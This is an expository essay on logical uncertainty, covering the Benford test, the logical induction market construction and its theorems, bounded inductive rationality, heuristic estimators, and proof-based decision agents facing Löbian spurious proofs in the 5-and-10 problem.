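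*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant et al., 2015) uses much larger numbers, written 3↑ⁿ3. For n = 1 the number is 3³ = 27, for n = 2 it is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and for n = 3 it is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each an exponent of the one below. A program passes the *Benford test* if it quickly assigns a probability to "3↑ⁿ3 begins with 1" and these probabilities approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

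A program passes the Benford test if the probabilities it gives to sentences of the form "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" converge to log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, as n grows. Arithmetic proves or refutes each of these sentences, so a coherent distribution gives each one a probability of 0 or 1. A program that gave 0.5 to every sentence it had not settled would fail the test. The value log₁₀ 2 rests on the unproved assumption that the leading digits follow Benford's law and have no other pattern that a fast program could exploit. "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" gives an algorithm that passes a general version of the test, which covers any simple sequence of sentences whose truth values look like independent tosses of a biased coin.

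MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates the task of assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between sentences from the task of assigning probabilities that match how often similar sentences are true. The second task includes deciding which sentences count as similar, since the same sentence may belong to one group whose members are usually true and another whose members are usually false. Researchers had an algorithm for each task but found it hard to combine them until *Logical Induction* (2016) proposed a single criterion, based on betting, that covers both.

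## Logical induction

The classical sure-loss argument concludes that a reasoner who trades bets at prices equal to her credences ought to know every theorem. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor propose a weaker standard. Their reasoner may lose some bets, but no opponent with modest computing power may win an unlimited amount from her while risking only a limited amount. They prove that a program can meet this standard and that many other good properties follow from it.

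### A market in theorems

The reasoner revises her credences once a day, forever. A *deductive process* is a program that gives her a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. Let Dₙ be the set of all sentences it has given her by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols.

Her credences are prices. If she gives a sentence a credence of 0.75, anyone may buy a share in it from her, or sell one to her, for 75 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

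A *trader* is a program that computes a trading strategy for each day n, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each sentence, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. Continuity prevents sudden jumps in the order as prices change. A trader cannot buy one share at every price below 50 cents and none at 50 cents or above, but it can reduce its purchases from one share to none over a range of prices, however narrow.

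A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without estimating whether a sentence is true. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 45 cents, the trader can buy A and sell "not not A", keeping 5 cents per pair whatever A means.

### What counts as exploiting the market

Many shares never pay out because the theory neither proves nor disproves the sentence, and others pay out only after a very long time. The definition therefore needs a way to value a trader's shares that have not paid out.

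A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It need not obey any other rule of logic. Equalities between closed terms are therefore unanalysed sentences, much like implications in Garber's account. If Dₙ contains f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a but nothing yet that connects them to f(a) = a, then f(a) = a is false in some worlds that are plausible on day n, although no function could behave that way. Later theorems rule these worlds out.

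A trader's net worth in a world is the money it has received minus the money it has spent, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true in that world, minus $1 for each such share it owes. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days n and all worlds that are plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of daily prices that no trader exploits.

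For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the deductive process releases it on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which it would lose in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day without limit, so it has exploited the market while risking at most $4.50.

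A trader can also exploit the market with shares that never pay out. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but A and B are each independent, so neither will ever be proved. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process has released "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader who could repeat the purchase indefinitely would exploit the market.

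### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

The program that *Logical Induction* describes simulates the traders and sets each day's prices in response to them. It has four parts.

1. *List the traders.* The program pairs every possible computer program with every possible time limit that is a polynomial in n. If a program does not produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every trader appears somewhere on this list.

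2. *Limit their budgets.* A trader with a budget of $1 may not make a trade that could leave it more than $1 down in any plausible world. If it tries to buy five shares at 40 cents, it could lose $2, so the program halves the order. A trader whose original strategy would already have lost the whole budget in some plausible world makes no further trades.

3. *Combine them.* The trader numbered k joins on day k, in separate copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because nobody knows in advance how much a successful strategy must risk. The program multiplies the trades of the copy with budget $b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything together. The result is a single large trader, the *trading firm*, which can never lose more than $2 in total.

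4. *Set the prices.* The program looks for prices at which the firm's trades cannot make a profit in any world.

Suppose only two traders are active, and both are interested in the same sentence. At a price of p dollars, one buys 0.8 − p shares and the other buys 0.2 − p (a negative number means selling). If the first has twice the weight of the second, the firm's total order is

2(0.8 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 1.8 − 3p,

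which is zero at p = 0.6. At 60 cents the first trader's purchases exactly match the second's sales, so the firm as a whole cannot gain or lose. If sentences like this one keep turning out true, the second trader loses money until its budget runs out. The price at which the firm's order is zero is then 0.8.

Such prices exist for many sentences at once because of a theorem L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century, that every continuous function from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves some point unchanged. The function used here adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a point this function leaves unchanged, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it cannot profit from either kind of trade.

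These exact prices may not be fractions, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the firm gains less than $1.

No trader can then exploit the market. If one did, the firm would contain a copy of it, at some fixed weight, with a budget large enough for the copy's gains to have no upper bound. The firm's other members could lose at most $2 between them, so the firm's gains would have no upper bound either, which is impossible because they always stay below $1.

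The program gets very little information about mathematics. Plausible worlds don't depend on the inner structure of sentences without connectives, so the deductive process could replace each of these sentences with a number and output only that, for example, number 8,517 is false and either 92,305 or 19,666 is true. All the theorems about logical inductors would still hold.

### A list of equalities with very long proofs

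Suppose a programmer has written a slow program and a faster replacement. Let sₙ be the slow program's output on input n, and tₙ the faster program's. The outputs always agree, but the axioms do not prove this in general, so the only way to prove sₙ = tₙ is to run both programs on n. Writing the equality down is quick, but suppose the deductive process does not release it until day 2ⁿ, and that the reasoner, who has no proof, prices it at 80 cents on day n, for every n.

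A trader that buys one share of each new equality eventually makes 20 cents on every share, but it does not exploit the market. By day 1,000 it has bought 1,000 shares, and only the first nine equalities have been released. It has made $1.80 on those nine and spent $792.80 on the other 991. Unless something else in Dₙ connects them, all 991 are false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost $791 overall. This possible loss grows without limit over time.

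A more careful trader buys a share only when all its earlier purchases have been proved:

| Equality bought | Day of purchase | Day of release | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ = t₁ | 1 | 2 | 20 cents |
| s₂ = t₂ | 2 | 4 | 40 cents |
| s₄ = t₄ | 4 | 16 | 60 cents |
| s₁₆ = t₁₆ | 16 | 65,536 | 80 cents |
| s₆₅₅₃₆ = t₆₅₅₃₆ | 65,536 | 2^65,536 | $1.00 |

This trader never risks more than 80 cents, and its profit has no upper bound. It exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep these prices. The same argument applies to any fixed price below $1. The day-n price of sₙ = tₙ must therefore tend to $1, although the proof arrives only on day 2ⁿ.

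The trader in the actual proof needs two refinements. It increases its purchases gradually as the price falls, because its trades must vary continuously with prices. It also may not have time to fully check whether the released theorems settle an equality, so it checks as much as it can and counts the equality as unproved until the check succeeds.

*Logical Induction* calls the general theorem *provability induction*. If a program can write down the nth sentence of a list in polynomial time, and every sentence on the list is a theorem, the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. If the theory refutes every sentence on the list, the credence tends to 0. Both results hold however long the proofs are. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

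Traders also bring together the prices of claims that are still open. Suppose nobody knows either output for input n, and the inductor's prices are 30 cents for "sₙ = 0" and 45 cents for "tₙ = 0". A trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 15 cents. Once the process has released sₙ = tₙ and what follows from it, the two shares have the same value in every plausible world, so the trades cancel out. The day-n gap between the two prices must therefore tend to zero. Logical inductors meet this requirement, called inductive coherence, for any list of pairs that a program can produce quickly.

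The same holds for every linear relation between truth values. If a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, then for large n, the credences on day n in the three possible outputs for input n will add up to nearly 1. If exactly three of seven sentences are true in each group on a long list, the seven credences will add up to nearly 3, even while the inductor cannot tell which three are true.

### Where the credences settle

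The price of any single sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. Each pair of trades would earn at least 20 cents, and the trader would never hold more than one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent. If a theorem's price converged to 90 cents, a trader could wait until the process had released the theorem and then make about 10 cents a day. Similar traders would exploit any lasting failure of the addition rule. In the limit, a logical inductor's credences are therefore one of Gaifman's mixtures of complete consistent theories, with a credence of 1 in every theorem of arithmetic, but the inductor is not logically omniscient on any finite day.

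For an independent sentence, the limiting credence is strictly between 0 and 1, a property called *non-dogmatism*. It cannot be 0, because a trader with $1 could then exploit the market. The trader would buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. As the price tended to 0, the trader would acquire an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world where it is true and each share is worth $1. This counts as exploitation even if the trader never receives a payment.

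The simpler the sentence, the further the limit is guaranteed to stay from 0 and 1. There is a constant C > 0 such that every sentence the theory does not refute has a limiting credence of at least C · 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Similarly, if a program can list an infinite set of axioms and they are consistent with the theory, the inductor gives a positive limiting credence to all of them being true together.

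Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, connect this to Solomonoff induction. They add to the language an infinite sequence of symbols that the axioms do not mention, each of which may be true or false, like the results of future observations. For any finite sequence of results, the inductor's limiting credence is at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's method gives it. The inductor also gives positive credence to some infinite sequences that get none from Solomonoff's method, such as those that encode a complete consistent extension of arithmetic.

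Non-dogmatism also prevents a logical inductor from satisfying the Gaifman condition, so checking every case of a true general law need not make it certain of the law. If "there is no odd perfect number" is true but independent of the axioms, the inductor's credence in it stays below 1 forever, although it comes to believe each separate claim that a given number is not an odd perfect number.

If arithmetic is consistent, then "no proof with at most n symbols leads to a contradiction" is a theorem for every n. A logical inductor's day-n credence in the nth such sentence therefore tends to 1. "Arithmetic is consistent" is not a theorem, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the inductor's credence in it tends to a limit below 1.

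A program that never halts gives a similar result. If the axioms do not prove that it runs forever, the inductor never becomes certain that it does. But for any computable function F, however fast it grows, the inductor's day-n credence that the program halts within F(n) steps tends to 0.

### Digits that look random

Logical inductors also learn to assign a credence near 0.1 to the claim that a distant decimal digit of π is a 7, if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

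The theorem concerns a list of sentences that the theory proves or disproves and that a program can write down quickly. The list is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if a fraction p of its sentences is true in the long run and no polynomial-time selection rule finds an infinite sublist with a different long-run frequency. The rule may depend continuously on the market's prices. For such a list, the inductor's day-n credence in the nth sentence tends to p. If shares in "the digit is a 7" repeatedly cost only 7 cents, a trader could keep buying them and make an average of 3 cents a share.

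A program can pass the Benford test for the same reason, assuming that leading digits have no pattern it could exploit. Provability induction is the special case p = 1. The credence of 0.1 in "this digit is a 7" lasts only until the deductive process has calculated that digit, and then moves to 0 or 1.

The theorem applies only to sentences that the theory proves or disproves. It therefore does not resolve the difficulty about a property F that holds for 90% of a range of numbers, because the sentences F(n) are independent of the theory.

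Long-run frequencies can also be a misleading test of good credences. Suppose a list of sentences is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block says that the same remote digit of π is even, and each block uses a different digit. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But if the fourth block's digit is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the fifth block's digit is odd, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. The frequency of truth may swing back and forth forever, so her credences will look badly wrong most of the time.

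For lists in general, *Logical Induction* therefore proves only that the average difference between credence and truth comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The average converges to zero if the proportion of true sentences converges, or if the reasoner learns whether each sentence is true before assigning a credence to the next.

### Sentences about the market's own prices

The language of arithmetic can describe the program that calculates the prices, so some sentences are about the inductor itself. One is, in effect, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". This sentence is true and worth $1 if its price on day n is 70 cents, but false and worth nothing if its price is 90 cents.

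If a trader bought one share at any price below 80 cents and sold one at 80 cents or above, the program would have no price at which trades balance. Continuity prevents this, because a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 cents must make no trade at some price in between.

As n grows, the day-n price of the nth such sentence tends to 80 cents. The price ends up slightly above or below 80 cents, and no trader can predict which well enough to profit.

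Logical inductors also learn what they currently believe and, on average, what they will believe. For any list of sentences that a program can write quickly, an inductor's current credence in a sentence on the list comes close to its current expectation of that credence at a chosen later date. If the inductor expected a sentence's price to rise from 40 to 60 cents, traders could profit by buying now and selling later.

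### No guarantee for any particular day

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows, and none of them gives a day by which it will have happened. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion.

In the careful trader's table, when proofs arrive on day 2ⁿ, the trader makes its first dollar on day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Until the trader's profits are large, the criterion allows the reasoner to price the equalities badly. It also does not require prices to be coherent on any given day, so the prices of A and "not A" may add up to 70 cents or $1.30.

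No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a deadline after which an inductor's credence in the theorem stays within that margin of 1. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would look for a day past the deadline on which the credence is still too low, and by non-dogmatism it would find one if the sentence were not a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, so together they would decide every case, which no program can do.

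The construction is also far too slow to use. To test a list of prices, the program may have to consider every way to assign true and false to the sentences the firm trades in. Forty sentences have about a trillion assignments, and the number doubles with each further sentence. The program may also have to test a vast number of price lists before one works. *Logical Induction* calls the running time "abysmal". An inductor could run faster if its traders were restricted to faster programs, but it would learn fewer patterns.

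*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that earlier models of bounded reasoners tended to treat the output of a deterministic computation as a random event, and credits logical inductors with avoiding this. It also points out that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and no useful estimates of how much computation a given task needs. Both gaps matter for predicting how an actual reasoner will behave.

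Garrabrant and colleagues concede that how their program changes its credences is "not very transparent". A mathematician who becomes more confident of a theorem after learning a lemma can usually say how the two are connected. The program's credences, however, are market prices, which change because the orders of many traders now balance at a different point. The theory specifies much more about where credences should end up than about how a single step of reasoning should change them.

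### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a related idea to an agent that makes a series of choices. In each round the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option in each round and promises a specific reward for it.

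The agent is *boundedly rational* in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has a reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent must follow the recommendation in some rounds, and in those rounds the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

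Consider a series of bets on binary digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a known amount xₜ, or an option that pays 1 if the digit in position 2ᵗ is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Suppose the agent can't predict these digits better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly xₜ. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Tests of it yield 0.5 on average, so its record improves and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the agent's estimates to 0.5. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit falls about 0.4 further behind with each test, so the agent may ignore its promises.

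The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of xₜ and 0.5. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by choosing the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the known amount when xₜ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the known amounts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent would average 0.625 a round, compared with 0.5 if it always took the known amount.

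The conditions also yield a sensible choice where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would take the first option, it would know that the second paid 1 and take that instead. If it knew it would take the second, it would know that the second paid nothing and take the first. A boundedly rational agent learns to take the first option and expect 0.5, because a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts 0.5 is always correct.

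These conditions are easier to state than the market criterion, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet them. But the guarantees also hold only in the limit, so an agent may choose badly in the first million rounds and still meet the conditions. The researchers say that their theory cannot determine at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), and that no theory could settle such questions in general.

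### Estimates that new arguments revise

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, have looked for a way to estimate a particular quantity from the arguments available now. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe a *heuristic estimator*, a program that would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess at the expression's value. It would treat two quantities as independent unless it had an argument that they were related.

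Number theorists have long reasoned like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime. If the primality of n and that of n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,247 pairs below one million. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which doubles the estimate to 12,494. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, to about 9,370, because 3 divides neither n nor n + 2 for only a third of all numbers n, whereas independence would give four ninths. Allowing for 5 lowers it to about 8,785, and allowing for every other prime gives 8,248. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

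The first correction made this estimate worse, and later ones repaired it, so the order in which someone considers the arguments can matter a great deal when time is short. A valid proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever anyone adds to it. The estimate is also not guaranteed to be accurate, and nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

In 2024 Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues proposed that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Given the same arguments, its estimate of its own error (the true value minus its estimate) should be zero. This resembles a logical inductor's agreement with its expected future credences, but it would have to hold for each estimate separately, not only in the limit. Christiano and colleagues also considered requiring the average error to be zero over a class of expressions, and found obstacles to this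 in two estimation problems. A general heuristic estimator remained hypothetical.

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published tests of more limited methods on a practical version of the problem, in which they estimated how often a small language model produces a particular output that is too rare to find by ordinary random sampling. One method fits a probability distribution to numbers the model calculates internally and extrapolates to the rare case. This method is closer to a heuristic argument than the other, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation.

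## Decisions that rest on unproved equalities

An agent that has to act cannot wait for a logical inductor's credences to settle. It must choose while many equalities are still unproved, and it must also decide how long to keep thinking. A program that reasons about its own code has a further difficulty, because one of the unproved equalities is about what it will do next.

### When an answer costs more than it can return

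Suppose a ticket costs 15 cents and pays $1 if a certain remote digit of π is a 7, and a computing service will find the digit for 10 cents. Savage complained that the standard theory requires the bettor to know the digit, whatever that costs. If she instead has a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7, she can calculate whether the service is worth its price. Without the service, she should decline the ticket, which is worth only 10 cents to her, so she gains nothing. With it, she will buy the ticket only if the digit is a 7, which gives her a 10% chance of gaining 85 cents, or 8.5 cents on average. The service costs more than that, so she shouldn't use it.

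This holds at any ticket price. At 5 cents she should buy without calculating, and the answer would add only 4.5 cents to her average gain. The answer is worth at most 9 cents, when the ticket costs 10 cents. In general, for a $1 ticket on a sentence with credence p, the answer is worth at most p(1 − p) dollars.

A partial answer can make the full one worth buying. Suppose she learns that the digit is odd. MacFie (2017) notes in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that it is natural to then give each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 a credence of 0.2. The 15-cent ticket now has an average gain of 5 cents, and knowing the digit would raise this to 17 cents. The full answer is therefore worth 12 cents, so she should pay the 10 cents for it.

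These calculations take the credences as given, but working them out also takes computation. MacFie argues that one cannot sensibly ask for the best credence that limited computation can produce for a single sentence, because a program that simply prints the right answer needs almost no computation. One can only compare methods that handle many sentences, by fixing a limit on computation and asking which method scores best on average within it. MacFie assumes that whoever makes this comparison can analyse any method, and says openly that the assumption is there to avoid a regress.

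### Looking for a proof or a counterexample

An agent can also use a credence to decide what to search for. Suppose a mathematician is 80% confident of a general law and has an hour to work on it. In that hour, she has a 10% chance of finding a proof if the law is true and she looks for one, and a 60% chance of finding a counterexample if it is false and she looks for one. The overall chances are 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% for a proof and 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% for a counterexample. If she only wants the question settled, she should look for a counterexample, even though she thinks the law is probably true.

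If she finds no counterexample, her credence in the law rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 91%. If a second hour offers the same chances as the first, she is now more likely to find a proof (about 9%) than a counterexample (about 5%). Searching for a proof for an hour without finding one would lower her credence only slightly, to 90%.

For some laws, a single test is very informative. MacFie mentions results, relevant to the four-colour theorem, according to which a large random case is almost certain to be a counterexample if any exist. Colouring one large random map with four colours would then be strong evidence for the theorem, though the results don't establish how large the map must be.

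Kurt Gödel gave an example in which looking for counterexamples soon becomes pointless. His law, which may have no proof, is that for every n from 2 upwards, a digit other than 0 appears between the nth and the n²th decimal digits of π. Gödel said that the law's probability tends to 1 as one checks more cases, and George Boolos asked when it would pass 0.999. If the digits behave like random draws, checking n = 2 is enough. That case holds because the third decimal digit is 1. The case n = 3 fails only if five particular digits are all 0, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and all the later cases together add almost nothing to the chance of failure.

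### An agent that has not proved its own output

In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that decides by searching for proofs. Slepnev's *What a Reduction of “Could” Could Look Like* (2010) takes two programs without inputs or random steps. One is the agent, whose output stands for an action. The other is the universe, which runs the agent somewhere inside it and outputs a payoff. The agent can read both programs, and it proceeds as follows:

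1. Search, up to a fixed length, for proofs of sentences of the form "if my output is a, the payoff is u".
2. Take the sentence with the largest u.
3. Output its a.

Slepnev tries this on *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Output 1 means taking only the closed box, and output 2 means also taking a second box that holds $1,000. The universe predicts the output by running the agent. Short proofs from the universe's code alone show that if the output is 1, the payoff is $1,000,000, and that if the output is 2, the payoff is $1,000. The agent outputs 1 and gets the million.

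The second of those sentences has an impossible premise, since the program can only output 1. This does no harm, because the agent acts on the first sentence, which makes that sentence's premise true.

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) asks how an agent can control a program whose code already determines its output. Nesov's answer relies on the agent not knowing every logical fact. The agent usually cannot infer what the universe program will output. It also cannot infer statements such as "my output is 1", but it decides whether they are true by choosing its output, and other facts follow from them.

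Nesov also explains why the agent has to work out for itself where its decision matters. Suppose the predictor runs a different program that always gives the same output as the agent. An agent that looked only for its own code in the universe would treat the prediction as fixed. If the agent instead proves that the two outputs are equal, it can suppose that its output is 1 and conclude that the prediction is 1 too.

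The agent's output takes finitely many steps to calculate, so the true equality about it is a theorem, just as Cole's equality already was in 1644. It is an open question only to the agent, and only until it acts. Nesov's follow-up, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, shows what would go wrong if the agent proved the equality too soon. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that had proved "my output is 2" could therefore prove "if my output is 1, the payoff is $100,000,000". It would then output 1 to get the payoff, so its theory would have proved something false.

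### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

That argument protects an agent that always picks the action with the largest payoff it has proved. Other ways of searching for proofs are less safe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with a simple universe that pays $5 if the agent outputs 5 and $10 if it outputs 10. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if my output is 5, the payoff is x, and if my output is 10, the payoff is y", where x is larger than y. If it finds one, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

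If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory that contains basic arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

Let P be "if my output is 5, the payoff is $5, and if my output is 10, the payoff is $0". The argument then runs:

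1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search succeeds, so it outputs 5.
2. The payoff is then $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because its premise is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The theory can prove this from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and outputs 5.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a theory T proves "if P is provable in T, then P". Then T with "not P" added as an axiom proves that P is not provable in T, which is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so "not P" contradicts T, and T therefore proves P.

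The problem is that the agent uses "if my output is 10, the payoff is $0" as a guide to what would happen if it took the $10. Everything the agent has proved is true, and its theorems are consistent. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the proof is valid and the agent's choice keeps its conclusion true. Writers on the subject call this kind of proof *spurious*.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to what the agent knows about its own search. The agent in this paper has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a sentence has a proof. For each action it asks about possible payoffs in a fixed order, records the first one that gets a "yes", and then takes the action with the largest recorded payoff. Applied to the same universe, with ties going to 10, the result depends on which payoff it asks about first:

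| First payoff tested for 5 | First payoff tested for 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | 5 |
| $0 | $0 | 10 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 10 |

In the first row, suppose "my output is not 10" were provable. The agent would record $0 for 10 and $5 for 5, and output 5. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. In the second row, the same reasoning proves "my output is not 5", and the agent takes the larger sum for a bad reason. In the third row, a proof that the agent will not output 10 would make it record $1,000 for 10. It would then take an action with a proved payoff of $1,000 but receive far less, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. If the theory proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent works down its list to the real payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, the only way to guarantee the best choice is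 to test the largest possible payoff first for every action.

Someone other than the agent can also run the bad search. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted in 2012 under the name cousin_it, describes an agent that accepts any valid proof that some action is best. If the person supplying the proofs looks only for ones that favour taking the $5, they will find one, by Löb's theorem, and the agent will take the $5.

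This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent might reasonably read short proofs first, and in the simple universe it would then take the $10, because the genuine proofs are short. But if the universe does a long calculation before paying the $10, the genuine proof has to work through that calculation, while the spurious one can skip it and stay short.

### Acting against any proof of one's own action

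Nesov suggested a remedy, which Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) makes precise. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether its theory proves "my output is not a" for some action a. If it does, the agent immediately outputs a. The inventors call this step "playing chicken with the universe".

In the choice between 5 and 10, the universe's code gives a proof of "if my output is 10, the payoff is $10". If there were also a proof of "if my output is 10, the payoff is $0", the two together would prove "my output is not 10". The agent would then output 10, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10.

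The rule is designed to keep proofs from settling the agent's output. For an agent with an oracle, the sentence "my output is 10" is independent of the theory, which can neither prove nor refute it. An ordinary program can follow the rule up to a limit on proof length, provided it searches for slightly longer proofs about its own output than about payoffs, since combining proofs of two conflicting payoffs adds only a few lines. Its output is then a theorem, but the agent cannot prove it within its limit.

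Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. I think the first complaint is weaker than it looks, because an agent needs to know what its actions would lead to, and knowing in advance which one it will take doesn't help with that. A more practical limitation is that Slepnev's agent needs a provable payoff for every action, which Slepnev notes is often unavailable in games between players with different aims.

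### Credences about one's own action

An agent with credences could instead compare the average payoff given each action. But if it is certain that it will not take some action, the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code always has this problem. A bounded agent can avoid it by giving each action a positive credence.

An agent that assigns positive probability to each of its possible actions can still have unreasonable beliefs about what those actions would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is nearly certain it will turn left. It would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other foolish things too. Turning right therefore looks disastrous to the agent, so it always turns left.

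Accurate credences are not enough either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a universe that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are true, the first because the agent does not take action 1, so a test that penalised only confidence in falsehoods would not penalise this agent.

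One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take every action, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from the results. This usually works, but it can mislead the agent when other people respond to its dispositions. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applying for a job as a security guard is interviewed by someone who can read her source code. The interviewer would reject her if her policy were to steal, but a theft that nobody could have predicted might go unpunished. If she tried theft at random, she would wrongly learn from the unpunished thefts that stealing is safe.

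### Supposing what one has not refuted

A *logical counterfactual* states what would be the case if a sentence that the axioms refute were true. An example is "if my output were 10, the payoff would be $10" for an agent that outputs 5. Under one proposal, such a counterfactual is legitimate for an agent as long as the supposition is consistent with what the agent has established so far. "Consistent" has to mean that the agent has not yet refuted the supposition. If it meant that no contradiction follows, an agent that accepts arithmetic could never suppose a false equality between closed terms.

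The proposal suits an agent that stores equalities the way a congruence closure program does. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent has proved that its output equals the prediction and that the payoff is a function of both. If it adds the assumption "my output is 1", then its output, the prediction and 1 all fall into one class, and congruence gives a payoff of $1,000,000. If it starts again with "my output is 2", the payoff is $1,000. If it had already proved that its output is 1, assuming that its output is 2 would put 1 and 2 in the same class.

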